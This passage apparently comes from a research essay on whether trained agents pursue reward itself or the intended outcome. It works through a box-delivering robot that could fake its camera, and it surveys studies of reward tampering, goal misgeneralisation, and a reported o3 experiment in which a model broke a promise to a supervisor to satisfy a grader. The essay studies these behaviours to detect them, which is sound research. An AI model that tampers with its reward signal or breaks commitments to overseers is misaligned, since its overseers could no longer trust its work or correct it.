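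A 2026 presentation by de Font Reaulx treats reward in a third way. In the standard formalism, the agent both learns from reward and maximises it. In de Font Reaulx's version, a hidden parameter θ determines what is valuable, the agent maximises that value, and reward signals are only observations of it. Such an agent would gain nothing from a reward it knew to be fake. But it still has to learn θ from the signals, and under one possible value of θ, what matters is that the signal is sent.

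### Goals that form before the agent discovers tampering

Suppose the robot delivers boxes for a year before it learns that a photograph would earn the same reward. If it already has a goal about the box, it would find the photograph useless for that goal. It might avoid the photograph to keep training from changing what it wants. But even with a goal about the box, the robot might still take control of its reward channel, since that would also stop further training from changing its goal.

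Cohen responds that a capable learner wouldn't commit to one explanation when its evidence fits two. In the interview, the host describes a game in which the agent gets reward for reaching a star that is always on the right of the screen during training. Some trained agents keep moving right when the star is elsewhere. A better agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and switch if no reward came. Cohen expects agents that can't do this to be less capable. He acknowledges that in some of these experiments the agent no longer receives any reward, so it can't notice its mistake.

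Evolution offers a possible counterexample. It selected people for having descendants, but few people have that as their goal, and they did not adopt it when they learned about evolution. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only with lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted anyone to them. A training algorithm with a world model can generate imagined situations, so it could reward a policy for exploiting a sperm bank before any existed.

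This is a good reply for training of that kind. If the robot's training includes imagined episodes with photographs, and the model correctly predicts that the register would hold a 1, training would strengthen the choice to use photographs even if the robot had never touched one. The reply doesn't apply to training that uses only real episodes. In that case, a goal about the box could last until the robot happened to earn reward some other way.

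### Training on fakes

The interview's other host suggests covering the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen imagines a button that marks such episodes. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". It still fits but is now longer, while the display hypothesis hasn't changed. Enough interventions like this might make the camera hypothesis so complex that the agent would never consider it, and Cohen says he would like people to investigate this.

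A stronger version would give the agent the correct reward in these conflict cases, instead of only marking them. Engineers could hang photographs in front of the robot's camera, look in the bin themselves, and enter a 1 or a 0 based on what they find. A few dozen episodes would refute the hypothesis that reward follows the image. They would not rule out the hypotheses that reward follows what the engineers enter or what the register holds, since both were correct in every conflict case. Training can include only fakes that the engineers can recognise. Whether the robot would also avoid fakes that deceive the engineers depends on how it generalises from those examples.

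### Agents that avoid untested actions

Cohen has designed an agent that violates assumption 2. It considers every model of the world that predicts its past observations reasonably well, and judges each action by the worst result any of them predicts. If all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. Because the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster, the agent gradually learns that they are safe, and Cohen argues that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

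Suppose the robot is unsure whether its reward follows the bin or the image. It expects 0.9 from delivering the box under either hypothesis. Showing the camera a photograph would earn 1 if reward follows the image and 0 if it follows the bin, so the pessimistic robot values that action at 0 and delivers the box. It does this however many steps it has left, unlike the agent that weighs the value of a test. But if a photograph falls in front of the camera by accident and the robot receives a 1, it may discard the hypothesis about the bin, and it would then choose the photograph over delivering the box.

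In the interview, Cohen cites RAMBO, a method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, as a practical design along these lines. One neural network chooses actions to raise expected reward, while another adjusts the model of the world to lower it, with the constraint that the model must still fit past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

Cohen is more wary of quantilisers that choose from the best small fraction of what a person might do. A model of human behaviour might give a one-in-a-million chance to actions that no person would take, because it can't rule them out. An agent that picks from the best trillionth of its options could then pick those actions. Cohen prefers that developers rely on agents that only imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that advanced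 imitators would threaten humanity.

### How each side expects learning to generalise

Cohen and Turner have to make different assumptions about the robot that has delivered boxes for a year and then learns about photographs. Cohen must assume that the robot treats its past rewards as evidence about an unknown source, keeps several explanations open, and counts a reward it has faked as no worse than any other. Turner must assume that the rewards strengthened whatever concepts the robot was using at the time, that these were mostly about boxes, and that they still guide the robot when it meets a new option. Extra sensors help only if the robot also finds the box much simpler to represent than the register.

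In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task, and that also tries to influence the signal itself. The result would not count if the system had received instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. A further prediction requires evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from imitating what the model had read about misaligned AI.

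As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a Claude model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against the view that any model trained by reward will tamper when it has the opportunity. It is weaker evidence about Cohen's long-term planners, which would also leave the reward function alone if they expected people to notice. Turner points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want the reward, may want it for some other purpose, or may just mean that it is trying to do well. A commenter on the LessWrong version, titled *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, suggests drawing the whole causal chain and asking which link the model's planning aims at.

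## How to tell what a learned objective refers to

To find out which link in the causal chain a robot's behaviour aims at, engineers have to create situations in which the links no longer change together. They can make a signal disagree with the world, remove or replace a sensor, add a new kind of sensor, see whether the robot checks a sensor that reports success, or edit the robot's internal states. Any of these tests can mislead, usually because the robot's beliefs, abilities or habits explain its behaviour just as well as its goal does.

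### Outcomes that survive disturbance

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls an outcome robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. If an experimenter moves a target while someone is reaching for it, the person's hand adjusts and still gets there, even if they haven't noticed the move. People wearing goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees miss at first but hit the target again after some practice. In both cases, the person reaches the target even though the light on the retina and the commands to the muscles vary.

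Shea counts small variations as the same input, since a mechanism that responds to 20°C will probably respond to 19.5°C too. Testing the box robot at ten slightly different lighting levels would therefore reveal little. Even if the robot still succeeds after engineers move the bin and change the camera, both the box in the bin and the 1 in the register are robust outcomes. Engineers can tell which one the robot maintains only by breaking the link between them.

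Shea also proposes an evidential test for what an internal state is about. We look for the correlation that would most improve the system's success at its task if it were stronger, and most reduce it if it were weaker. Suppose an internal state M determines when the robot stops work. M matches the camera image 98% of the time, the image matches the box 95% of the time, and the errors are independent.

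| Change to M | M matches the box | M matches the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 98% |
| Perfect match with the image | 95% | 100% |
| Perfect match with the box | 100% | 95% |

The test favours the box as what M is about if the robot's task is to get the box into the bin, and the image if its task is to get the right image. So we have to know the task before we can use the test, and we can't tell the task from a training history in which the box and the image went together. Shea also warns that the test is fallible. Weakening the right correlation may do little harm if a backup mechanism keeps performance up, and a robot with several sensors has such backups.

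### When the signal and the world disagree

Vision researchers have long used conflict cases to compare two cues. They show a network an image with, for example, the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of a clock, and see which label it chooses. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard score:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

The score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. A network that chose the shape for 30 images, the texture for 70 and something else for 900 would have a shape bias of 30%, although 90% of its answers matched neither. The cues also overlap. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images includes colour and parts of outlines. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes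 that a network that follows texture may still encode shape. Likewise, a robot that follows a photograph may still represent the box.

A robot may also mistake a photograph for the box. If the photograph falls in front of its only camera, the robot will stop work whether its goal is the box or the image. The test is informative only if the robot can tell that the photograph isn't the box, perhaps from another sensor or because it hung the photograph itself.

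In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

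The researchers had to describe both parties' preferences because models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the other party shared it. They put the preferences in training documents rather than in prompts because models can recognise a conflict in a prompt as a test. In one such case, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Finding no difference is hard to interpret, since the model may not have absorbed the documents or may not recall them during the task.

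Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Anthropic also trained a model with a hidden objective, so that it could check the investigating teams' findings against a known answer.

### Taking sensors away and adding new ones

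Suppressing one cue at a time shows how much a system relies on it without forcing a choice between two cues. If the robot delivers fewer boxes with its camera disconnected, it relied on the camera, but this doesn't reveal its goal, because a robot whose goal is the box also needs to see. If its performance doesn't change, its other sensors may be compensating.

Watching what the robot tries to do is more informative. If the camera is disconnected, a robot whose goal is the image has no reason to deliver boxes to it, while one whose goal is the box can continue with the scale and the touch sensor. However, a neural network that has never received a blank image may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. Engineers could get it used to outages during training, but rewarding deliveries that produce no image might also change its goal. They could instead replace the camera with a laser scanner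 and let the robot learn, without reward, how the scanner's readings relate to the box.

Adding a new kind of sensor tests whether the robot can pursue its goal using evidence that played no part in forming that goal, as Dretske's open-ended learner uses new signs of a snake. Suppose engineers add a microphone and train only the robot's predictive model on the sound, so that it learns that a box landing in the bin makes a thud. They then stage an episode in which the camera shows the box in the bin but there was no thud. If the robot's goal concerns the box itself, the silence is evidence that the goal may not have been met.

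A robot whose goal is the image might also use the thud to predict what the camera is about to show, so the engineers should run the test after the camera already shows success. They also shouldn't use reward to teach the robot about the microphone, because that training could create the goal they are trying to detect.

### Checking good news

Shea explains elsewhere that, in Ruth Millikan's theory, the system that uses a representation can also test whether it has been applied correctly. Catching a mistake by thinking does less harm than acting on it. This suggests another test, which is whether the robot makes any effort to verify a camera reading that indicates success.

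Let e be the chance that the report is false, g the gain from discovering and correcting the error, and c the cost of checking. A robot whose goal is the box should check if

e × g > c.

If g is 0.9 and c is 0.05, the expected gain from checking is 0.018 when 2% of the reports are false, which is less than c, and 0.18 when 20% are false, which makes checking worthwhile. A robot whose goal is the image gains nothing from checking in either case. So engineers need to make false reports fairly common, and make sure the robot knows this, before they interpret a failure to check.

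The test must use a sensor reading that indicates success, because both robots have a reason to repair a camera that shows an empty bin after a real delivery. A robot that wants reward may also check a reading of success if it expects an engineer to inspect the bin, or if its training rewarded checking. The best test is therefore one in which checking affects neither the robot's reward nor anyone's opinion of it.

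### Editing what the agent represents

Researchers can also change an agent's internal states and see whether its behaviour changes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Three distances within the maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. This suggests that the network had at least two goals and that the situation affected which one it pursued.

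At one layer, the network's activity formed 128 grids, and the researchers found information about the cheese's location in 11 of them. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activation values often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. In another experiment, they replaced the values in the 11 grids with those from other mazes. At the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divided, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of mazes when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit did, so the researchers had probably not found every mechanism involved.

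In later experiments, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the plans of an agent that pushes boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). They trained simple classifiers to read from the agent's internal state where it would move and where it would push each box. They then edited that state to make the agent choose a longer route over a shorter one. This worked in 56% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of route, while random edits of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

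A state that can be decoded from a model doesn't necessarily control its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded the approximate location of the goal from a language model navigating a grid, but editing a single layer at the positions they had decoded didn't change the model's moves. Edits had an effect only when made at every layer at once. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did change the behaviour of Claude Fable 5 by steering it away from its internal representation of the grader, which also lowered its reward in training.

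Editing does not by itself solve the distality problem. The maze network saw only an image, and cheese always appeared with cheese-coloured pixels. Its behaviour depends on an internal trace that occurs with both, so the edits can't show which of them the trace is about. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal direction in language models that encodes whether they are on the right track. The paper identifies this direction using games in which a model guessed a hidden rule and the user answered each guess with +1 or −1. Correct guesses and the user's approval went together, so the direction could reflect either.

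The same applies to the box robot. Engineers need conflict cases to find separate internal states for the box, the image and the register. They could then make the robot represent the bin as empty without changing its representations of the image or the register. If it went to fetch the box, that would be good evidence that its goal was the box.

### What behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume the agent chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

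Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, the first of which helps 40% of patients and the second 60%. An observer wants to predict which one the AI will choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. They construct two causal models that fit all the existing data. In one, the first treatment would help 20% of these patients and the second 80%. In the other, the first would help 80% and the second 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict its choice.

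They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Let z be the new condition, and suppose the outcome is either success or failure and the agent has no other information when it decides. The observer can rule out decision b if there is an alternative a for which

P(success and z | a) + P(failure and z | b) > 1,

where the probabilities come from the familiar environment. Neither term can be larger than the probability of z. So if z is a photograph in front of the camera, and the robot's decisions don't affect how often this happens, photographs must have been there in more than half of the earlier episodes. Knowing more about the causal structure can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything.

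These results assume that the observer knows what the agent values. If the agent has learned a proxy and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended outcome, past behaviour places no limits on what the agent will prefer in the new environment. So even a long record of successful deliveries can't show what a robot would do with a photograph.

Even watching the robot hang a photograph doesn't show what it believes, since it may have mistaken the photograph for part of the job. One remedy is to measure beliefs separately. Arghal and colleagues decoded the language model's internal map of the grid and compared its moves with that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These errors are better explained by an inaccurate map than by a different goal.

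### Four tests for the box robot

Suppose the register holds a 1 when the camera, the scale and the touch sensor agree, meaning that all three report the box. The robot plans ahead and correctly predicts what each of its actions would do, and any shortcut is easier for it than a delivery.

| Test | Goal is the box | Goal is the camera image | Goal is agreement among the sensors | Goal is the reward register |
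|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the box is within reach | Delivers the box | Hangs the photograph | Delivers the box | Delivers the box |
| A switch writes a 1 to the register | Delivers the box | Delivers the box | Delivers the box | Presses the switch |
| Engineers disconnect the camera, and reward now depends on the other two sensors | Delivers the box | Tries to reconnect the camera | Delivers the box if two sensors are enough, otherwise tries to reconnect the camera | Delivers the box |
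| All three sensors report the box, but a new microphone recorded no thud | Looks in the bin | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Engineers can use the photograph to identify a robot whose goal is the image, the switch to identify one whose goal is the register, and the microphone to identify one whose goal is the box. A robot whose goal is agreement could get the same results as one with only a habit of delivering boxes. To tell them apart, engineers could offer the photograph together with a brick that sets off both the scale and the touch sensor. The robot whose goal is agreement would use them, but the one with the habit probably wouldn't.

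The last column covers several possible goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want reward for their current action, those that want reward for the whole episode, and those that want developers to select them for deployment. The third kind might leave the switch alone if engineers read the logs. A robot could also have a mixture of goals, as the maze network did, so engineers should repeat each test in many situations.

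### An experiment on richer sensing

None of these tests shows whether extra sensors caused a robot to have its goal. To find out, researchers would need to train many robots that differ only in their sensors. In a simulated workshop, half the robots could use only a camera to decide how to act, while the other half used a camera, a microphone and a touch sensor. Separate sensors, all of one kind, would set the reward. Every robot's camera would show these reward sensors and their readings, so that the robot could learn what affects them. With two sets of sensors for guiding actions and five sources of reward, there would be ten groups of robots.

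| Source of reward | How often the reward is wrong |
|---|---|
| One ordinary sensor | 10% |
| A vote of three sensors that always err together | 10% |
| A vote of three sensors that err independently | 2.8% |
| One better sensor | 2.8% |
| The simulator's record of the box | 0% |

The following comparisons would isolate the effects:

- **Number of observation channels:** compare robots that have one channel to act on with those that have three, keeping the source of reward the same.
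- **Number of reward channels:** compare one ordinary sensor with three that err together. The reward is equally accurate in both groups.
- **Independence:** compare three sensors that err together with three that err independently. This also makes the reward more accurate, so the independent sensors need a second comparison, with the one better sensor. If those two groups behave alike, several independent channels help only by reducing errors.
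- **Source of reward:** compare the simulator's record with each kind of sensor. The source can matter only through episodes in which the sensor and the box disagree.

A further group, with three different kinds of reward sensor but the same pattern of errors, would show the effect of variety.

After training, the researchers would freeze the robots' parameters and offer each robot one action that fakes the readings of all its reward sensors at once. The action has to take the same effort in every group. Otherwise, robots with three reward sensors might deliver more boxes only because their sensors are harder to fool. The robots also have to be able to predict what the action does. They could learn this from recordings of another robot taking the action, with updates only to their predictive models. The researchers should first try the tests on robots programmed to have each of the four goals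 in the table.

Two robots with the same sensors may learn different goals by chance, so the sample size is the number of robots trained, not the number of test episodes. With 20 robots per group, or 200 in all, the researchers could probably detect a rise from 20% to 60% in the share that refuse the fake, but not a rise from 20% to 35%. To also test stability, they could resume training with the fake available and record how long each group keeps delivering boxes.

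## What learning systems do with extra input channels

Researchers have tested parts of this design, mostly to make robots and classifiers perform better. They varied the channels a system acts on, kept the source of its reward or training labels the same, and counted successes. Only a few experiments also checked what the trained agent was trying to reach, and those varied the training situations instead of the channels.

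### Sight and touch

Sferrazza, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of the Senses*, gave simulated robots a camera and touch sensors. The robots had to push a peg into a tight hole, open a door by its handle, or turn a cube in a human-like hand. The camera produced 64-by-64-pixel images, and the touch sensors measured pressure and sideways force at many points on the gripper or hand.

The method hides parts of the image and parts of the touch readings, and trains a network to fill in what is missing. Reinforcement learning trains the robot's policy on the same network's internal states, so the whole quantity that training minimises is

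L = error in the image + β × error in the touch readings + reinforcement-learning loss,

where β sets how much the touch readings count. The network can use the image to help fill in a missing patch of touch readings, and the reverse. This should favour internal states about whatever affects both, such as the position of the peg in the gripper.

The researchers then tested the robots in conditions they had not met in training. The peg robots, trained on 18 peg shapes, received two new ones. The door was in a different place and had ten times the friction. The cube weighed twice as much, and the camera had moved slightly. Over five training runs per method, robots trained on both senses matched or beat all the alternatives, and did much better than robots trained on images alone. Robots that learned their internal states from both senses but acted on the camera alone kept much of the advantage.

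This is good evidence that touch can improve what a robot represents, because the camera usually showed enough for these tasks. It is weak evidence about the robots' goals. The reward came from the simulator's record, such as the distance between the peg and its target, so touch was only an observation channel. No test gave a robot the right image or the right feel when the peg was not in the hole.

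### Driving with some sensors missing

A system with several sensors can be more fragile than one with a single sensor if it comes to need all of them at once. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, studied this problem in a car-racing simulator. Their car had a laser rangefinder, a front camera and physical measurements such as its speed and position on the track. They trained the driving policy with sensor dropout, which disconnects a random selection of the sensors but always leaves at least one, so the same policy has to drive with any of the seven possible combinations.

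When the researchers added mild noise to the sensors, this policy's score fell by 9.8%, to about 22,900, while a comparison system's fell by 51.7%, to about 7,300. But the comparison system had a separate policy for each sensor and a controller that chose among them, so dropout was not the only difference.

A single network with all three sensors, trained without dropout, is a more direct comparison. It drove badly when some of the sensors failed, especially the camera, which supplied 87.9% of its input values. The policy trained with dropout could keep driving without the camera and the laser, but its score at the end of training was slightly lower.

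The researchers also penalised the network for choosing different actions when it used different sensors. For one of their two learning algorithms, the variance in steering across sensor combinations was 0.118 without dropout, 0.082 with dropout, and 0.014 with both dropout and the penalty. Unlike merely connecting three sensors, this training produces something close to what Dretske's argument requires, because each route is enough by itself and leads to nearly the same response.

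### Networks trained on separate channels

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks end up with similar representations whichever channel they learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images and text, on this view, as projections of one underlying reality, like the two sets of shadows in Reichenbach's cube. If a network trained on pictures and another trained on text become more alike as they become more capable, the structure they share may well come from the world, since the two networks have no sensor in common.

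Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each picture, they found the k most similar pictures according to the image network, and the k texts most similar to its matching text according to the language network. They then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, conclude that this evidence is much weaker than later work suggested. The overlap collapsed when they used more pairs, unless they increased k in proportion. In a small collection, two networks can score well if both place dogs near other dogs. In a collection with thousands of dogs, they would have to place the same dogs closest together, and the results do not show that they do. Among recent language models, the overlap also stops rising with model strength.

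*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that correcting for this removes most of the apparent rise in overall similarity with scale, but nearest neighbours still match more often in larger networks. So as networks grow, their representations become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are.

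*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures based on covariance cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two networks might both have a state that occurs with dogs and with distant foxes, but their agreement would not show whether the state represents only dogs or either animal. The paper suggests looking at what representations do in a task.

The surviving evidence supports a modest claim, that different channels lead networks to similar broad groupings of things.

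### One channel crowding out another

A network that receives several channels may not learn from all of them. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action from about 240,000 videos. The channels were images, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. The figures below are the percentages of new videos that each network classified correctly.

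| Channels | Joint network | Best network with only one of those channels |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (images) |
| Images and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (images) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (images) |

Joint training on images and sound produced better results on the training videos than single-channel training, but worse results on new ones. This is surprising because a joint network could ignore the extra channel and do just as well as the single-channel one. The researchers attribute the result to the network learning details of the training videos that don't hold elsewhere, at a different rate for each channel.

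Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each channel a weight proportional to G/O², where G is how much the network's performance on new videos improves and O is how much the gap between its performance on training videos and on new ones grows. If two channels bring the same improvement but one widens the gap twice as much, that channel gets a quarter of the weight. With this method, images and sound together reached 75.8%, so the sound did contain useful information, which ordinary training had used badly.

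Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how much a network relies on each channel. Their network for recognising hand gestures had one branch for colour images and another for depth, with connections between them. Replacing the depth information that reached the colour branch with its average value reduced that branch's accuracy by 63%. Doing the same to the colour information that reached the depth branch reduced that branch's accuracy by only 1%. The network was therefore using depth almost exclusively. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that a network relies on whichever channel it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. Balancing the channels' learning speeds during training improved results on three datasets.

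But the fastest or strongest channel does not always win. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved for a simplified network that joint training learns only some of the channels, and that the winner depends partly on the network's random starting values. Let Γ measure how well the network has picked up a channel's signal for one class. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

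Γ(t+1) = Γ(t) + η A Γ(t)^(q−1),

where η is the learning rate, A is the strength of the signal and q is at least 3. A channel with a higher Γ therefore grows disproportionately faster. Suppose q is 3, A is the same for two channels, and they start at 0.011 and 0.010. With small steps, the second channel will have reached only about 0.10 when the first reaches 1, so a lead of 10% has become a tenfold lead. Once the first channel is good enough to classify the training examples, little error remains for the second to correct.

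A channel with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues show that even a far weaker one has some chance. The network still classifies every training example correctly, so nobody can tell from its training record that it has neglected a channel. Errors appear on new examples in which the winning channel carries too little information. In an experiment with pictures and text, the picture half of a joint network had zero accuracy on some kinds of item that a picture-only network could sometimes recognise.

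Suppose engineers add a scale to the box robot and train its network on the camera and scale together. If the network learns to rely mainly on the camera, it may have no internal state that distinguishes the box from its image, even though the scale's readings contain the information needed to do so. The identifiability theorems guarantee that the information is in the record, but not that ordinary training will extract it.

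These three papers are about classifiers, which have no goals in the relevant sense, but robots have a similar problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that robot models that take written instructions are largely insensitive to changes in the wording, and cites an explanation that the dense stream of visual data overrides the sparse instruction. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, which is the channel that specifies the task.

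### When more information makes imitation worse

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what an expert would do in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses an imaginary car to show how this can fail. A light on the car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it predicts the driver's actions well. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

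The brake light is only an illustration, but the researchers created the same problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol in a corner of the screen. Networks given this symbol needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks without it, or never played as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower.

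Copying the previous action predicts an expert well if the expert seldom changes actions. If a driver presses or releases the brake in one frame out of fifty, copying is right 98% of the time, but a car that only copies its previous action never starts to brake.

Ordinary-looking inputs can have the same effect. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where one network received the car's past positions and another didn't. The first predicted the expert better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the second.

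"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a way to keep an imitation learner from relying on the previous action. The method trains one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, tries different subsets in the environment, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. In two of the control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol showing the previous action. Trying the policies works because it produces situations missing from the expert's demonstrations, in which the previous action no longer matches what the expert would do.

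A more recent experiment found a similar problem on physical robots. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. Such robots usually receive camera images and proprioceptive readings, which report the positions of their joints and gripper. The researchers then changed the table's height and counted successes in 30 attempts.

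| What the robot received | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and position readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras and position readings, with random errors of up to 5 cm in height during training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Cameras only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Cameras only, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

With accurate position readings, the robot could memorise what to do at each height without looking at the table. Removing the readings forced it to use its cameras. Adding random errors to the readings also helped, even though it made them less informative, because a given reading no longer went with one particular movement. The robot without position readings did better when its cameras could see more, so extra sensing was useful once the robot could no longer memorise movements by height.

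Across the pick-and-place, shirt-folding and bottle-fetching tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after sideways shifts. The method depends on the robot choosing movements relative to its current position. These results again measure only performance, and the arm that failed at 72 cm might have had no goal, only a memorised movement.

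The same confusion can affect a learned reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which a network learned a reward function from people's choices between robot movements, as in Christiano and colleagues' work. In all three robot tasks, the network could learn to reward features that merely correlated with what people wanted, even after training on many choices.

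*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes this family of problems as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or repeated queries to the expert, which take a lot of time. No one has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### Moving the coin

Counting an agent's successes can't reveal a wrong goal if that goal leads to the same successes as the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes tests in which an agent had to go to one of two places. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

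Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Those agents went to the coin wherever it was in the test.

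In both experiments, the agents saw the same kind of image throughout, with no added channel, so the training situations alone changed what they pursued. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese appeared somewhere in a region near the top-right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The researchers also examined which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had. The agent consisted of a policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and seemed to respond to the wall beside it. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 attempts that reached it. One training signal had produced two different proxies in the same agent, the wall for the critic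 and moving right for the policy, so an agent's value estimates may not reveal what it will do.

In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had appeared together in training, and the reward did not favour colour, so the preference must have come from how the network learns.

### Finding the levels that matter

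A small share of situations in which the intended and wrong goals conflict may not always be enough to train out the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the intended goal is to reach a coin, which is at the end of the level in 98% of levels. A policy that always heads for the end loses at most 2% of the total available reward, so training that stops within 5% of the best possible result could produce it. In general, if the two goals conflict in a share α of levels and training stops within ε of the best average reward, it can leave the wrong goal in place whenever α ≤ ε.

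Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for the level where the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is largest:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here θ is the level, π is the trained policy, V is its expected reward, and the maximum covers every possible policy π′. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent goes to the coin. If training brings the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the policy is within ε of the best possible reward under any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. In simulated grids, agents trained with existing methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but still did so in some cases.

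The theorem assumes that the reward is reliable in levels where the goals conflict. This holds in CoinRun because the game's own code registers the coin. If a box robot's reward depended on a camera, its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible score) would too. A robot that delivers boxes would have the highest regret in levels where a photograph is within easy reach, so the adversary would keep choosing those levels until the robot used the photographs.

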